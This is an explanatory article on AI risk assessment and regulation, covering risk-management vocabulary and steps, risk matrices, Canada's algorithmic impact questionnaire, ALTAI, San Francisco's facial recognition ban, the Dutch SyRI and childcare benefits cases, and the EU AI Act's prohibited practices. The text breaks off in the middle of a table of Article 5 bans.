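# AI risk assessment tools, risk management, and bans on dangerous uses of AI

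## Risk, harm and the steps of risk management

AI risk assessment means working out what harm an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Developers assess systems before releasing them, and employers and public agencies assess them before using them. Their tools range from questionnaires to laboratory tests of what a model can do. They use the findings in risk management, the continuing work of reducing possible harm and watching for more of it. Governments have also banned some uses of AI, whatever precautions a developer offers.

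Much of the vocabulary of risk management is older than AI. Engineers developed it for consumer products, aircraft and nuclear plants. These carry some danger however well people build them, so someone has to decide how much is tolerable.

### Hazard, risk and harm

Suppose an employer uses a program to score thousands of job applications, and recruiters read only those near the top. The developer trained the program on the employer's past hiring decisions, and most of the people hired were men.

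The usual definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which two international standards organisations wrote for people who draft safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which here is the biased training data. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so it depends on how often the program keeps a qualified woman off the shortlist and how badly that harms her. Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it. An acceptance criterion is a rule, set in advance, about how much risk is tolerable.

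An invented example shows how the terms relate. Testers submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and in 3 pairs out of 100 only the man's version makes the shortlist. The developer retrains the program on corrected data, and the figure falls to 1 pair in 200. On this evidence, the program passes if the developer's criterion, set beforehand, was to tolerate at most 1 in 100, but fails if it was 1 in 1,000.

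Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so something can be safe and still carry some risk. The tolerable level depends on the current values of society. The guide advises against using the word "safe" where it adds nothing, because readers may take it as a guarantee. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

These definitions don't cover some of the harm the ranking program can do. Guide 51 limits harm to injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment, and a woman who misses an interview because of her sex has suffered none of these. The EU's 2024 AI Act uses the same formula for risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, but it also aims to protect fundamental rights. European standards bodies have therefore widened the definition of harm in their draft standard *AI Risk Management*,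 which went out for comment in May 2026. The draft takes most of its risk vocabulary from Guide 51 but adds "interference with fundamental rights" to the definition. Such interference counts as harm even if the person loses nothing by it and never learns of it. The standard was still a draft that autumn. Its German public enquiry closed on 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the catalogue entry from DIN, Germany's standards institute.

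Rights are hard to fit into a calculation of probability and severity. *AI Risk Management* distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit in any circumstances, from qualified rights, where the law permits some interference under certain conditions. A tolerance of 1 in 100 could make sense only for a qualified right, if at all, because no rate of interference with an absolute right is tolerable.

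### Risk to an organisation and risk to people

ISO, one of the two bodies behind Guide 51, defines risk differently in its general standard ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018). There, risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. The standard is for managing the risks that organisations face in any sector.

An employer that followed ISO 31000 might list a discrimination lawsuit among the risks of its ranking program, along with bad publicity and the chance of filling vacancies sooner than its competitors. An assessor who started from Guide 51 would leave these out and look for harm to other people. The two lists lead to different remedies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of how risk management applies to the most capable general-purpose AI, points out that "risk treatment" in ISO 31000 includes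 transferring or accepting a risk, neither of which reduces harm. An employer that buys insurance against discrimination claims has treated its own risk, but its applicants are just as likely to be discriminated against.

ISO 31000 can cover such harm, but only if the organisation chooses to include it. An organisation can make fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, and a threat to fair treatment is then a risk in the ISO sense. This dependence on the organisation's choice was a difficulty for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, when it considered which standards could support the AI Act. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* found that existing international work on AI tended to protect the objectives of the organisations using it, and called for standards that deal with risks to individuals. The later European draft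 follows that advice and expressly excludes the management of risks that organisations face. A third edition of ISO 31000 is in committee draft, according to ISO's catalogue page for *Risk management*.

### The five steps

Standards divide risk management in slightly different ways. Guide 51, for example, includes finding hazards in risk analysis, while ISO 31000 treats identification as a separate step. Ziosi and colleagues combine the structure of ISO 31000 with the safety content of Guide 51 to get five steps: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

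Planning produces a written scope and a set of criteria. The developer of the ranking program records its purpose (shortlisting warehouse staff, say), whom it affects and how people might foreseeably misuse it, for instance by running it on current employees to choose whom to dismiss. The developer also sets the acceptance criterion at this stage, before anyone can adjust it to suit the results. Older industries have firm figures for acceptable risk. In US aviation, Ziosi and colleagues report, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI has no such settled figures. The draft *AI Risk Management* would oblige providers, the companies that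 market AI systems under their own names, to set objective criteria, but it leaves the level of acceptable risk to them.

Risk identification produces a risk register, a list of what could go wrong. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a good register also records its assumptions, methods and changes between versions, so that an outsider can trace why a risk is on the list or missing from it. Assessors draw on taxonomies of AI risk, interviews with experts and reports of past incidents. Most incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which are biased towards events that attracted publicity rather than those that are most frequent or severe.

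In the analysis step, assessors estimate the level of risk for each entry. For the ranking program, they estimate likelihood from the paired CVs and judge severity by how a lost interview affects someone's life. They can add evidence from outside testers and from systems already in use. Tests of general-purpose models need particular care because most of them measure what a model can do, while the risk also depends on who has access to the model, what they want from it and which safeguards limit them.

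Evaluation compares the estimate with the criterion and ends in a decision to accept the risk or reduce it. Many developers of advanced models assess only marginal risk at this stage, meaning the difference in risk between the new system and some baseline. The employer in the example could argue that its recruiters were more biased than the program that replaced them, which would matter if true. But the choice of baseline is open to abuse. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, their own previous model or competitors' products. If each company accepts a little more risk than the last release carried, the total can rise a lot without any single decision looking reckless.

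There is also no agreed way to combine separate risks. A ranking program might pass on sex discrimination but fail on privacy, and it is unsettled whether one failure should mean the whole system fails.

Mitigation adds safeguards that lower the risk, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. Safety engineers rank measures by how dependably they work: design changes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. For the ranking program, this would mean first retraining on better data, then adding a check that blocks any shortlist with a suspicious imbalance, and finally putting a warning in the manual. This order is based on experience that guards can fail and people often don't read manuals. Once the measures are in place, the assessor estimates the risk again, and evaluation and mitigation repeat until the risk meets the criterion or the developer gives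 up on the product.

Risk management continues after release. The provider compares evidence from monitoring real use with its earlier estimates. The AI Act's definition of post-market monitoring, as published by the European Commission, covers collecting and reviewing this experience to find out whether the provider must take corrective or preventive action immediately. The cycle could restart if a rejected applicant complains, the program is updated, or an employer decides to use it for nurses instead of warehouse staff. That last change falls outside the original scope, so the work returns to planning.

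### Failure modes, fault trees and the risk matrix

AI assessors inherited most of their techniques from other industries. In failure mode and effects analysis, for example, the analyst breaks a system into elements and asks how each could fail, why, with what effect, and what would catch the failure. In a program that ranks job applicants, one element might read dates from CVs. It might record a year of maternity leave as unemployment because it has no category for parental leave, which would lower the applicant's score. A recruiter who read the CV might catch the error.

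A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event down to its causes. The top event could be that a qualified woman misses the shortlist because of her sex. The analyst joins the causes below it with "or" where either is enough and with "and" where both must happen. Suppose that biased training data lowers her score enough to keep her off the shortlist in 2 cases out of 100, the faulty date reader does so in 1 out of 100, and the two are independent. The probability that at least one of them happens is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 3 percent. A recruiter must also fail to correct the error. If recruiters miss nine such errors in ten, the probability of the top event is about 2.7 percent.

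The tree is useful partly because it exposes a weak safeguard. Recruiters who check only the shortlist never see the women missing from it, so they catch none of these errors and the figure returns to 3 percent. Techniques of this kind suit a program with one purpose and a known set of parts. Ziosi and colleagues warn that they are harder to apply to the most capable general-purpose systems, because they were developed for bounded, predictable machinery.

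The risk matrix requires far less of its users. It is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. An assessor places a risk in a cell and reads off its rating. Matrices are now used in fields as different as highway construction and terrorism analysis, and national and international standards have encouraged their spread. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that they can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

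For example, a four-cell grid might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and divide each scale at 0.5. A risk above 0.5 on both scales rates high, a risk below 0.5 on both rates low, and any other risk rates medium. Expected loss is likelihood multiplied by severity.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.51 | High | 0.26 |
| B | 0.49 | 1.0 | Medium | 0.49 |
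| C | 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.14 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |

Risk A is just above the threshold on each scale and is rated high. Risk B has the maximum severity and a likelihood only 0.02 below A's, but it is rated medium. An organisation that addressed its highest-rated risks first would spend money on A before B, even though the expected loss from B is nearly twice as large.

Moving the cut does not fix the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that risks with the same expected loss lie along a curve, while the edges of the cells are straight lines, so the two can never coincide. In the grid above, the high cell holds expected losses from 0.25 up to 1, and each medium cell holds losses from 0 up to 0.5. Mistakes happen between 0.25 and 0.5, where these ranges overlap.

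How much this matters depends on how the risks are distributed. If they are spread evenly over the grid, a medium-rated risk has a larger expected loss than a high-rated one in only about 2 pairs out of 100. But real risks are seldom spread evenly. Likelihood tends to fall as severity rises, because common mishaps are often mild and disasters are often rare. If likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, as they do for C and D, every low-rated risk has a larger expected loss than every medium-rated one. A coin toss would then rank these pairs better than the matrix does, and Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

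Cox also worked out which colourings would at least be consistent. A grid of nine cells in green, yellow and red has only one, as Eight to Late explains: the whole row of lowest likelihood and the whole column of lowest severity are green, the cell in the opposite corner is red, and the remaining three are yellow. The top and bottom ratings are then in the right order, but everything in the lowest band of likelihood is green, including rare catastrophes.

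People still use risk matrices for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk as a practitioner, credits them with provoking discussion, keeping workshops on track and giving priorities some consistency, and thinks the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. These benefits justify holding the workshop more than they justify using the matrix. Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions, and noted that two users can give opposite ratings to the same risk.

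*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales (2021)* argues for replacing risk matrices with fully quantitative methods that use ranges of values and probability distributions. Researchers have begun to try this for AI, but a precise number can hide how little anyone knows, and some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to quantify. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows developers to present their risk estimates as a matrix, a score or a probability distribution.

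### Three ways to stop a system

Tools such as a risk matrix, a fault tree or a set of paired CVs produce findings, which have no effect until somebody acts on them. A risk management system sets out who must act and when. In the draft *AI Risk Management*, such a system includes a policy for setting acceptance criteria, competent staff, a plan, a file of records and a duty on top management to review the process. The law can require a company to run one. A ban instead forbids a use of AI altogether, and no safeguard or favourable test result makes that use lawful.

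Legislators can ban a whole category of use, as Article 5 of the AI Act does for a list of practices that includes certain kinds of manipulation. Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, describes the Act as essentially product-safety law, with stricter requirements for higher risks, and places the prohibited practices at the top of the scale because their risk to EU values is unacceptable. Judging whether a risk is acceptable is part of risk evaluation, but here the legislature has made that judgment once for every system in the category. A company cannot avoid the ban by showing that its own product has a low residual risk.

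A public authority can instead remove one system without banning that type of use. The European Commission's list of AI Act definitions distinguishes withdrawal, which keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, from recall, which brings back or disables a system that customers already have. National market surveillance authorities check systems and can order such measures. These decisions depend heavily on evidence about the individual product. If an authority found that the ranking program excluded women far more often in use than in the developer's tests, it could act against that program while rival programs stayed on sale.

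Finally, the developer can withhold its own model. Several companies that build the most capable models have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers use a threshold as the point at which to withhold the model or stop development, while others use it to trigger stricter protections and carry on. Either way, the company that wants to sell the model also chooses the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it. In aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers have to meet it.

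## 2016 to 2020: questionnaires for government algorithms, and the first bans

By the mid-2010s, public agencies in the United States used software to estimate which defendants would reoffend, direct police patrols, grade teachers and match children with schools. Few had to disclose any of this. The public learned about it mostly from journalists, researchers and people who filed records requests. In 2016, for example, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of racial bias in the risk scores that courts consulted at sentencing.

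Police in New Orleans used a predictive policing platform for years with little public notice. The data company Palantir provided it for free under a 2012 agreement. Because the police did not buy it, the city council had less chance to see it. After the news site The Verge reported on it in February 2018, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

### The AI Now proposal

The AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, argued that a proper review before deployment might have led New Orleans to reject the system. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) sets out the institute's procedure. An agency would first publish its own definition of an "automated decision system", which should cover a program that allocates housing but not a spell-checker. It would then list the systems it used or planned to use, examine each one for inaccuracy, bias and harm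 to particular communities, and arrange for outside researchers to test it after launch. The public could comment before the agency committed itself. The agency would repeat the process regularly, perhaps every two years.

Much of the AI Now proposal came from environmental law. US federal agencies must write an environmental impact statement before they take actions that could significantly affect the environment. Reisman and colleagues acknowledge that these statements have not solved environmental problems, but say they have made agencies more sensitive to them and the public better informed. The other model was the data protection impact assessment in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers automated systems that use personal data to evaluate people. An organisation that finds a high risk must consult its data protection authority, but it does not have to publish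 the assessment or let outside researchers examine the system, both of which the AI Now proposal required.

The proposal also included safeguards against an assessment becoming "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". Anyone who thought an assessment inadequate could complain to an oversight body or go to court, and a successful challenge could keep the system out of use. Vendors would have to waive trade secrecy claims over their test results.

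### Canada's questionnaire

Canada soon required an assessment with the same name. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covers federal systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a benefit or a visa. An early text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees the directive, exempted national security systems and any system developed or bought before April 2020.

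The department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire itself at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, then publishes the final version. An early edition had about 60 questions, including "Who collected the data for training your system?", according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The current edition has 106. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, last modified in May 2026, lists the points for each part.

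| Part | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| Mitigation score | 41 | 77 |

Officials add up the points from the first six parts to get the raw impact score. The twenty impact questions concern people's rights, health and income, and whether the effects of a decision are lasting or reversible. They carry less weight than the questions about data. A project with the worst possible answers to all twenty and no points elsewhere would score 31 percent of the maximum and rate as "moderate impact". Because the points are summed, harmless answers can dilute serious ones, though real projects with grave effects usually score points in other parts too.

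Officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. They therefore get no credit for safeguards they can't confirm, but they also score unknown risks as low, so a department that knows little about its system can end up with a lower risk rating than one that has looked into it.

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the project in one of four levels. The Government of Canada sets the number of expert reviewers by level. At the two highest levels, people must intervene at specific points and a human must make the final decision, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

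| Level | Score | Peer review | Must a human make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | No |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | No |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Yes |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | Yes |

Whatever a system's level, departments must consult their lawyers before development starts, test and monitor its results, and give people a way to contest decisions.

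Level I requires little beyond this. One published assessment covers a machine-learning model that helps the employment department decide which older insurance claims to recalculate. The model scored 30 points, which put it in Level I, so the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists no peer review, no analysis of effects by gender and other characteristics, and no notice to the public. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, but clients who haven't been told about the model have less reason to ask.

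### Fifteen percent off for safeguards

Before assigning a level, officials deduct 15 percent from the raw score if the mitigation score is at least 80 percent of its maximum. Otherwise, they leave the raw score unchanged.

Suppose a department wants a program to approve or refuse applications for a housing grant, and its answers to the questionnaire add up to 93 of the 169 risk points, or 55 percent, which puts the project in Level III. The department also reports good data checks, an audit trail and strong privacy protection. These earn it 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just enough to reach the 80 percent required for a deduction. The deduction takes 14 points off the raw score, leaving 79, or 47 percent, which moves the project down to Level II.

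The drop from Level III to Level II lets the program refuse people on its own. At Level III, a human would have had to make the final decision on every application. The department avoids that safeguard by describing others, which may not serve the same purpose. An audit trail, for example, helps to reconstruct a wrongful refusal afterwards, but it does not let an official prevent one. The department could get this reduction without consulting anyone, because the other mitigation questions alone are worth 67 points.

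There is a case for the deduction, since it rewards departments for planning safeguards at the design stage, when they are cheapest, and is limited in size. A project with a raw score of 95 percent stays in Level IV however good its safeguards are. Only projects slightly above a boundary can move down. For example, a project can drop from Level III to Level II only if its raw score is no higher than about 58 percent.

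Still, the deduction confuses how much is at stake with how much risk remains after safeguards. The raw score is meant to measure the stakes, and the level determines which safeguards the department needs. Safeguards reduce the remaining risk, but they don't make a housing grant matter less to the applicant. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat applies this reasoning elsewhere in its instructions, under which a department's level stays the same after it puts the safeguards required for that level into place. It would be more consistent to set the duties from the raw score and publish the mitigation score beside it.

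### What came of the Canadian assessments

Departments published few assessments in the first five years. The public register had 18 entries in April 2024, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. Joanna Redden of Western University and other researchers compiled that database from records requests, news reports and parliamentary documents. It listed 303 government uses of AI, The Logic reported.

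Some of the 303 uses probably needed no assessment, so these figures do not mean that 285 were missing. For example, the Canada Revenue Agency had used software to gauge the tone of its own internal audit reports, which involved no decisions about taxpayers. Other systems were too old for the directive or exempt from it. Still, the assessments could not have served as a guide to the government's AI. When the government later built a federal AI register, it had to combine them with records requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other existing lists, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

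The quality of the assessments also varied. For *AI Governance on the Ground*, written for the World Privacy Forum, a research group, Kaye (2024) interviewed the officials who run the process. By then departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them about immigration systems. Benoit Deshaies, who led the team, told Kaye that the assessments had improved but were not equally good. IT departments had often written the early ones without help from lawyers or anyone with expertise in human rights. Deshaies thinks assessments are more robust when departments consult his team, but they do not have to.

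In 2023 the government amended the directive to cover internal services and to require departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review findings before launching a system, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's draft *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had listed peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's problems.

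There is no documented case of a Canadian assessment stopping a project. Kaye describes none, and the scoring makes one unlikely, because even the highest score leads to more duties and never to a refusal. But departments must publish the final assessment before a system goes into production, so a project that officials dropped at the design stage might leave no public trace. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the federal register, cautions that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how agencies carry them out. The study makes only this general point, but an agency that assesses its own project has an obvious incentive to proceed.

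The assessments have been more useful to outsiders. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia and a critic of the process, found an unusually detailed analysis alongside the assessment of a program that sorts applications for youth work permits. Tao and other lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the program categorised applicants. They had asked for such documents before with little success. In this case, publishing the questionnaire gave lawyers something to investigate, although the questionnaire itself did not uncover a danger.

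### The European list, and who checks the answers

The EU's first assessment tool for AI was a voluntary list of questions for any organisation that develops, buys or uses AI. An independent expert group set up by the European Commission published it in July 2020. The list, usually known as ALTAI, covers seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The group revised the list after testing a draft, partly through fifty in-depth interviews with companies.

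The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) includes many practical questions for organisations, such as whether users might rely too much on a system, whether anyone has tried to attack it, and whether it can be stopped safely. One form of human oversight in the list includes the power to decide not to use the system in a given situation. The list also recommends a separate assessment of fundamental rights beforehand. EU law later made such assessments compulsory for some users of AI.

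The obvious objection to ALTAI is that nobody checks the answers. Inside Global Tech (2020), a technology-law blog, pointed out that ALTAI was not mandatory and had no certification scheme through which a company could show that it had followed the list. Organisations could also skip questions they thought irrelevant. The experts did not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI would meet the seven requirements.

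The wording of the questions makes this worse, because many of them are about whether the organisation has a process, such as one for testing a system for bias. The developer of the CV-ranking program described earlier could truthfully answer yes without having to say what the tests found or how much bias it would accept.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI intended its questions to prompt reflection rather than to certify systems. Ideally, a mixed team of developers, lawyers, managers and the staff who would use the system would discuss them. A team that takes the exercise seriously may well notice a problem it would otherwise have missed, but a company can skip the list without anyone outside knowing. Canadian departments also assess themselves, but they have to do it and publish the result, so a lawyer like Tao can at least read what they wrote.

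### San Francisco bans facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 1 to ban city departments from using facial recognition. EFF, a digital rights group that supported the measure, called San Francisco the first major US city to pass such a ban. The board's *Administrative Code* (2019) bars departments from obtaining, keeping or using the technology, or using information that comes from it. The original ordinance did not cover federally regulated facilities at the airport and port, and it let the district attorney and the sheriff claim an exemption for investigations and prosecutions.

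The supervisors justified the ban with a single finding that the danger of facial recognition to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits", and that the technology would worsen racial injustice and expose people to continuous government monitoring. They gave no probabilities and did not compare one product with another.

San Francisco's supervisors treated other surveillance technology differently. A department that wants licence-plate readers, for example, must write an impact report on their purpose, cost, likely effect on civil liberties and results elsewhere. A city technology committee then drafts a policy and discusses it at a public hearing, and the supervisors vote on it. The rule also covers gifts and grants, so a free system like the one in New Orleans would have needed approval. This procedure included much of what AI Now recommended, but the city chose not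 to use it for facial recognition.

San Francisco's review was started by a 2014 incident in which an automated licence-plate reader misidentified Denise Green's car as stolen. Six police officers stopped Green and forced her to her knees at gunpoint, and the city later spent $500,000 to settle the resulting lawsuits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019). The city banned facial recognition, which had played no part in Green's case, but still allowed licence-plate readers, subject to an impact report.

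Campaigners argued for this difference. The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* records that a coalition of groups for civil rights, racial justice, LGBTQ people, immigrants and homeless people backed the ordinance. EFF objected that facial recognition misidentified women and people of colour more often than others, but it also argued that a perfectly accurate system would still be dangerous, because the government could use it to track people in real time. If that is right, no accuracy test could have shown the technology to be safe, and better accuracy might have made it more dangerous.

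Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, disagreed. Castro argued that critics who compared the United States with China ignored American constitutional protections, and that the ban would leave the city with outdated technology. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that San Francisco's police had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017, so the ban had little immediate effect on their work.

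The ban has also lasted better than the assessment procedure. By July 2024, the San Francisco Administrative Code let police use some new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval, and exempted certain cameras and drones. The code still banned facial recognition, although the city had reworded the ban in late 2019 to refer to software and devices that the city issues.

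### The Dutch court and SyRI

The Dutch government used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) to look for benefit and tax fraud. Two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax office, could ask the social affairs minister to combine their records on the residents of an area. An agency replaced names with codes and ran the combined data through a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones, and dropped every case below a threshold. Analysts then examined the remaining cases with the real names restored and decided whom to report as worth investigating. The government did not tell these people that a report existed.

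A coalition of civil society groups sued the state, and a large trade union joined them. According to the American Society of International Law, Philip Alston, the United Nations' expert on extreme poverty and human rights, submitted a brief warning of threats to the rights of the poorest in particular. The coalition and the union won in February 2020, when the Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

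The judges accepted much of the government's case. They agreed that the country urgently needed to fight fraud, which was costing it large sums, and they did not object to risk profiles as such. But they found that the law did not strike a fair balance between catching fraud and respecting private life, mainly because nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked.

The state had kept the model and its warning signs secret. It gave only a few examples of the signs, such as a bank balance that grew very quickly in a year, or someone who rented several garages and registered several vehicles within a short time. It also maintained that inspectors had validated the model, but the law didn't show how. People couldn't defend themselves against a report because they didn't know about it and couldn't examine the method that produced it.

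Because the model was secret, the judges also could not tell whether the government had done enough to prevent discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The judges saw a real risk that the model would make connections based on bias against poor people or immigrants, though they did not find that this had happened. Human review of the results did not satisfy them because the final selection was secret too.

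The Hague District Court held missing information against the government. Under Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, an official who cannot answer a question about risk records the lowest score.

They also found that SyRI could draw on so many kinds of personal data that it was hard to think of one it excluded. Each participating body decided whether its data were necessary, and no one independent reviewed the combined data in advance. The committee advising the minister was made up of organisations with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding.

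The government had carried out a privacy impact assessment of the legislation as a whole, and argued that it therefore did not need to assess each SyRI project. The GDPR allows this in some circumstances, but the assessment was older than the GDPR, and the judges could not tell whether it met the newer requirements. The state also had not explained why it could not assess individual projects, given how intrusive they were and that there had been only about five.

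The ruling was narrower than early reports suggested. The judges declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect on the groups that sued and the people they represented. Alston's statement, reproduced in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), described the ruling as an order to halt the system immediately. The judges also refused to make the government disclose its risk models, and they left public bodies free to exchange data under other parts of the law. A new fraud-detection law with better safeguards could still have been lawful.

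### The childcare benefits scandal

A second Dutch affair came to a head later in 2020. Unlike the danger in the SyRI case, which the judges could not confirm, the harm had already happened. Over more than a decade, the tax administration had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits, which drove many into serious debt. In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the administration had discriminated by using applicants' nationality as an indicator in a system that selected risky applications. In December, a parliamentary committee called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

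Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament did most to expose the scandal, and the national ombudsman had criticised the administration's methods as early as 2017. Much of the damage came from decisions people made after the software had selected a file. Officials demanded a full year's benefit back over small errors such as a missing document, and for years the courts upheld this practice. An assessment of the risk model alone might have caught the use of nationality but would have missed the repayment rules that ruined families.

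## 2021 to 2024: how the EU chose which uses of AI to ban

In April 2021, three months after the Dutch government resigned, the European Commission proposed an EU-wide law on AI. Parliament and the national governments spent about three years amending it, and it entered into force as the AI Act on 1 August 2024.

The Act divides AI systems into four tiers by risk. Article 5 prohibits the practices in the top tier because legislators judged their risk to fundamental rights and EU values unacceptable. The second tier covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and policing, which are legal if their providers and deployers meet set requirements. The third tier carries only transparency duties. For example, the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The Act leaves the lowest tier largely unregulated.

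The same technology can appear in more than one tier. An employer may not use software that infers emotions from its workers' faces, but a shop may use that software on its customers if it meets the duties for high-risk systems. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a guide to Article 5 from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the Act bans certain uses of a technology, not the technology itself.

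*Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter on Article 5, calls the legislators' own judgment of the banned uses a "top-down approach to risk". The history of the list suggests that bargaining shaped it at least as much as risk assessment did.

### From four bans to eight

The Commission proposed four bans. The first covered subliminal techniques meant to distort people's behaviour and likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The second protected people whose age or disability made them easy to exploit. The third stopped public authorities from scoring people's trustworthiness. The fourth stopped police from using live facial recognition and similar technology in public places, except to find victims, prevent attacks or locate people suspected of any of 32 kinds of crime.

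In June 2021 two data protection bodies called for much broader bans in a joint opinion. They were the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. They wanted to ban all AI that recognises people in public places, nearly all emotion recognition, and systems that use people's faces and bodies to sort them by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation. That November more than a hundred civil society groups made similar demands and added predictive policing to the list.

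In December 2022, national governments agreed to extend the ban on social scoring to private companies and to protect people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. But they kept the exceptions for police.

Parliament took up most of the campaigners' list in June 2023. It voted to ban live biometric identification in public places without exception, and it added four new bans:

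- sorting people by sensitive characteristics from biometric data
- predicting crime by profiling individuals
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- recognising emotions in policing, border control, workplaces and schools

The ban on collecting facial images was a response to Clearview AI, an American company that had copied billions of photographs from websites and charged police to search them. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, so the practice was arguably already illegal.

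All four additions survived the final negotiations in December 2023, but three were narrowed. Police and border guards may still use emotion recognition. Parliament's ban on crime prediction would have covered any prediction based on profiling, while the final ban covers only predictions based solely on it. The ban on sorting people gained an exception for labelling data. Parliament also gave up its total ban on live identification. The final Act kept the three police exceptions, but it halved the list of crimes to 16 and required them to carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three. Parliament had also wanted to ban most searches of recorded footage, but the Act classifies them as high-risk instead.

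The ban on manipulation became wider in some respects and narrower in another. A draft from spring 2023, reproduced in the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary *AI Act* (2023), had already replaced "physical or psychological harm" with "significant harm", so financial losses could count but minor injuries no longer did. The draft also covered deceptive techniques, and systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it.

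The Commission published an impact assessment with its original proposal. Parliament made its additions two years later by voting on amendments, without a new assessment of the same kind.

### The eight bans and their conditions

The bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission published 135 pages of guidance on them, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). This was at first an approved draft, because formal adoption had to wait for the translations, according to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means.

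Each ban applies only if all of its conditions are met. For the first seven, one condition is that somebody puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The eighth covers only use, so companies may still sell live facial recognition. The table lists the remaining conditions as the Commission interprets them.

| Article 5(1) | Practice | Conditions that must all hold | Exceptions |
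|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulation | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect, by impairing informed decisions; causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | None listed, but lawful persuasion is outside the ban |
| (b) | Exploiting vulnerability | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation; aims to distort behaviour materially or has that effect; causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | None listed |
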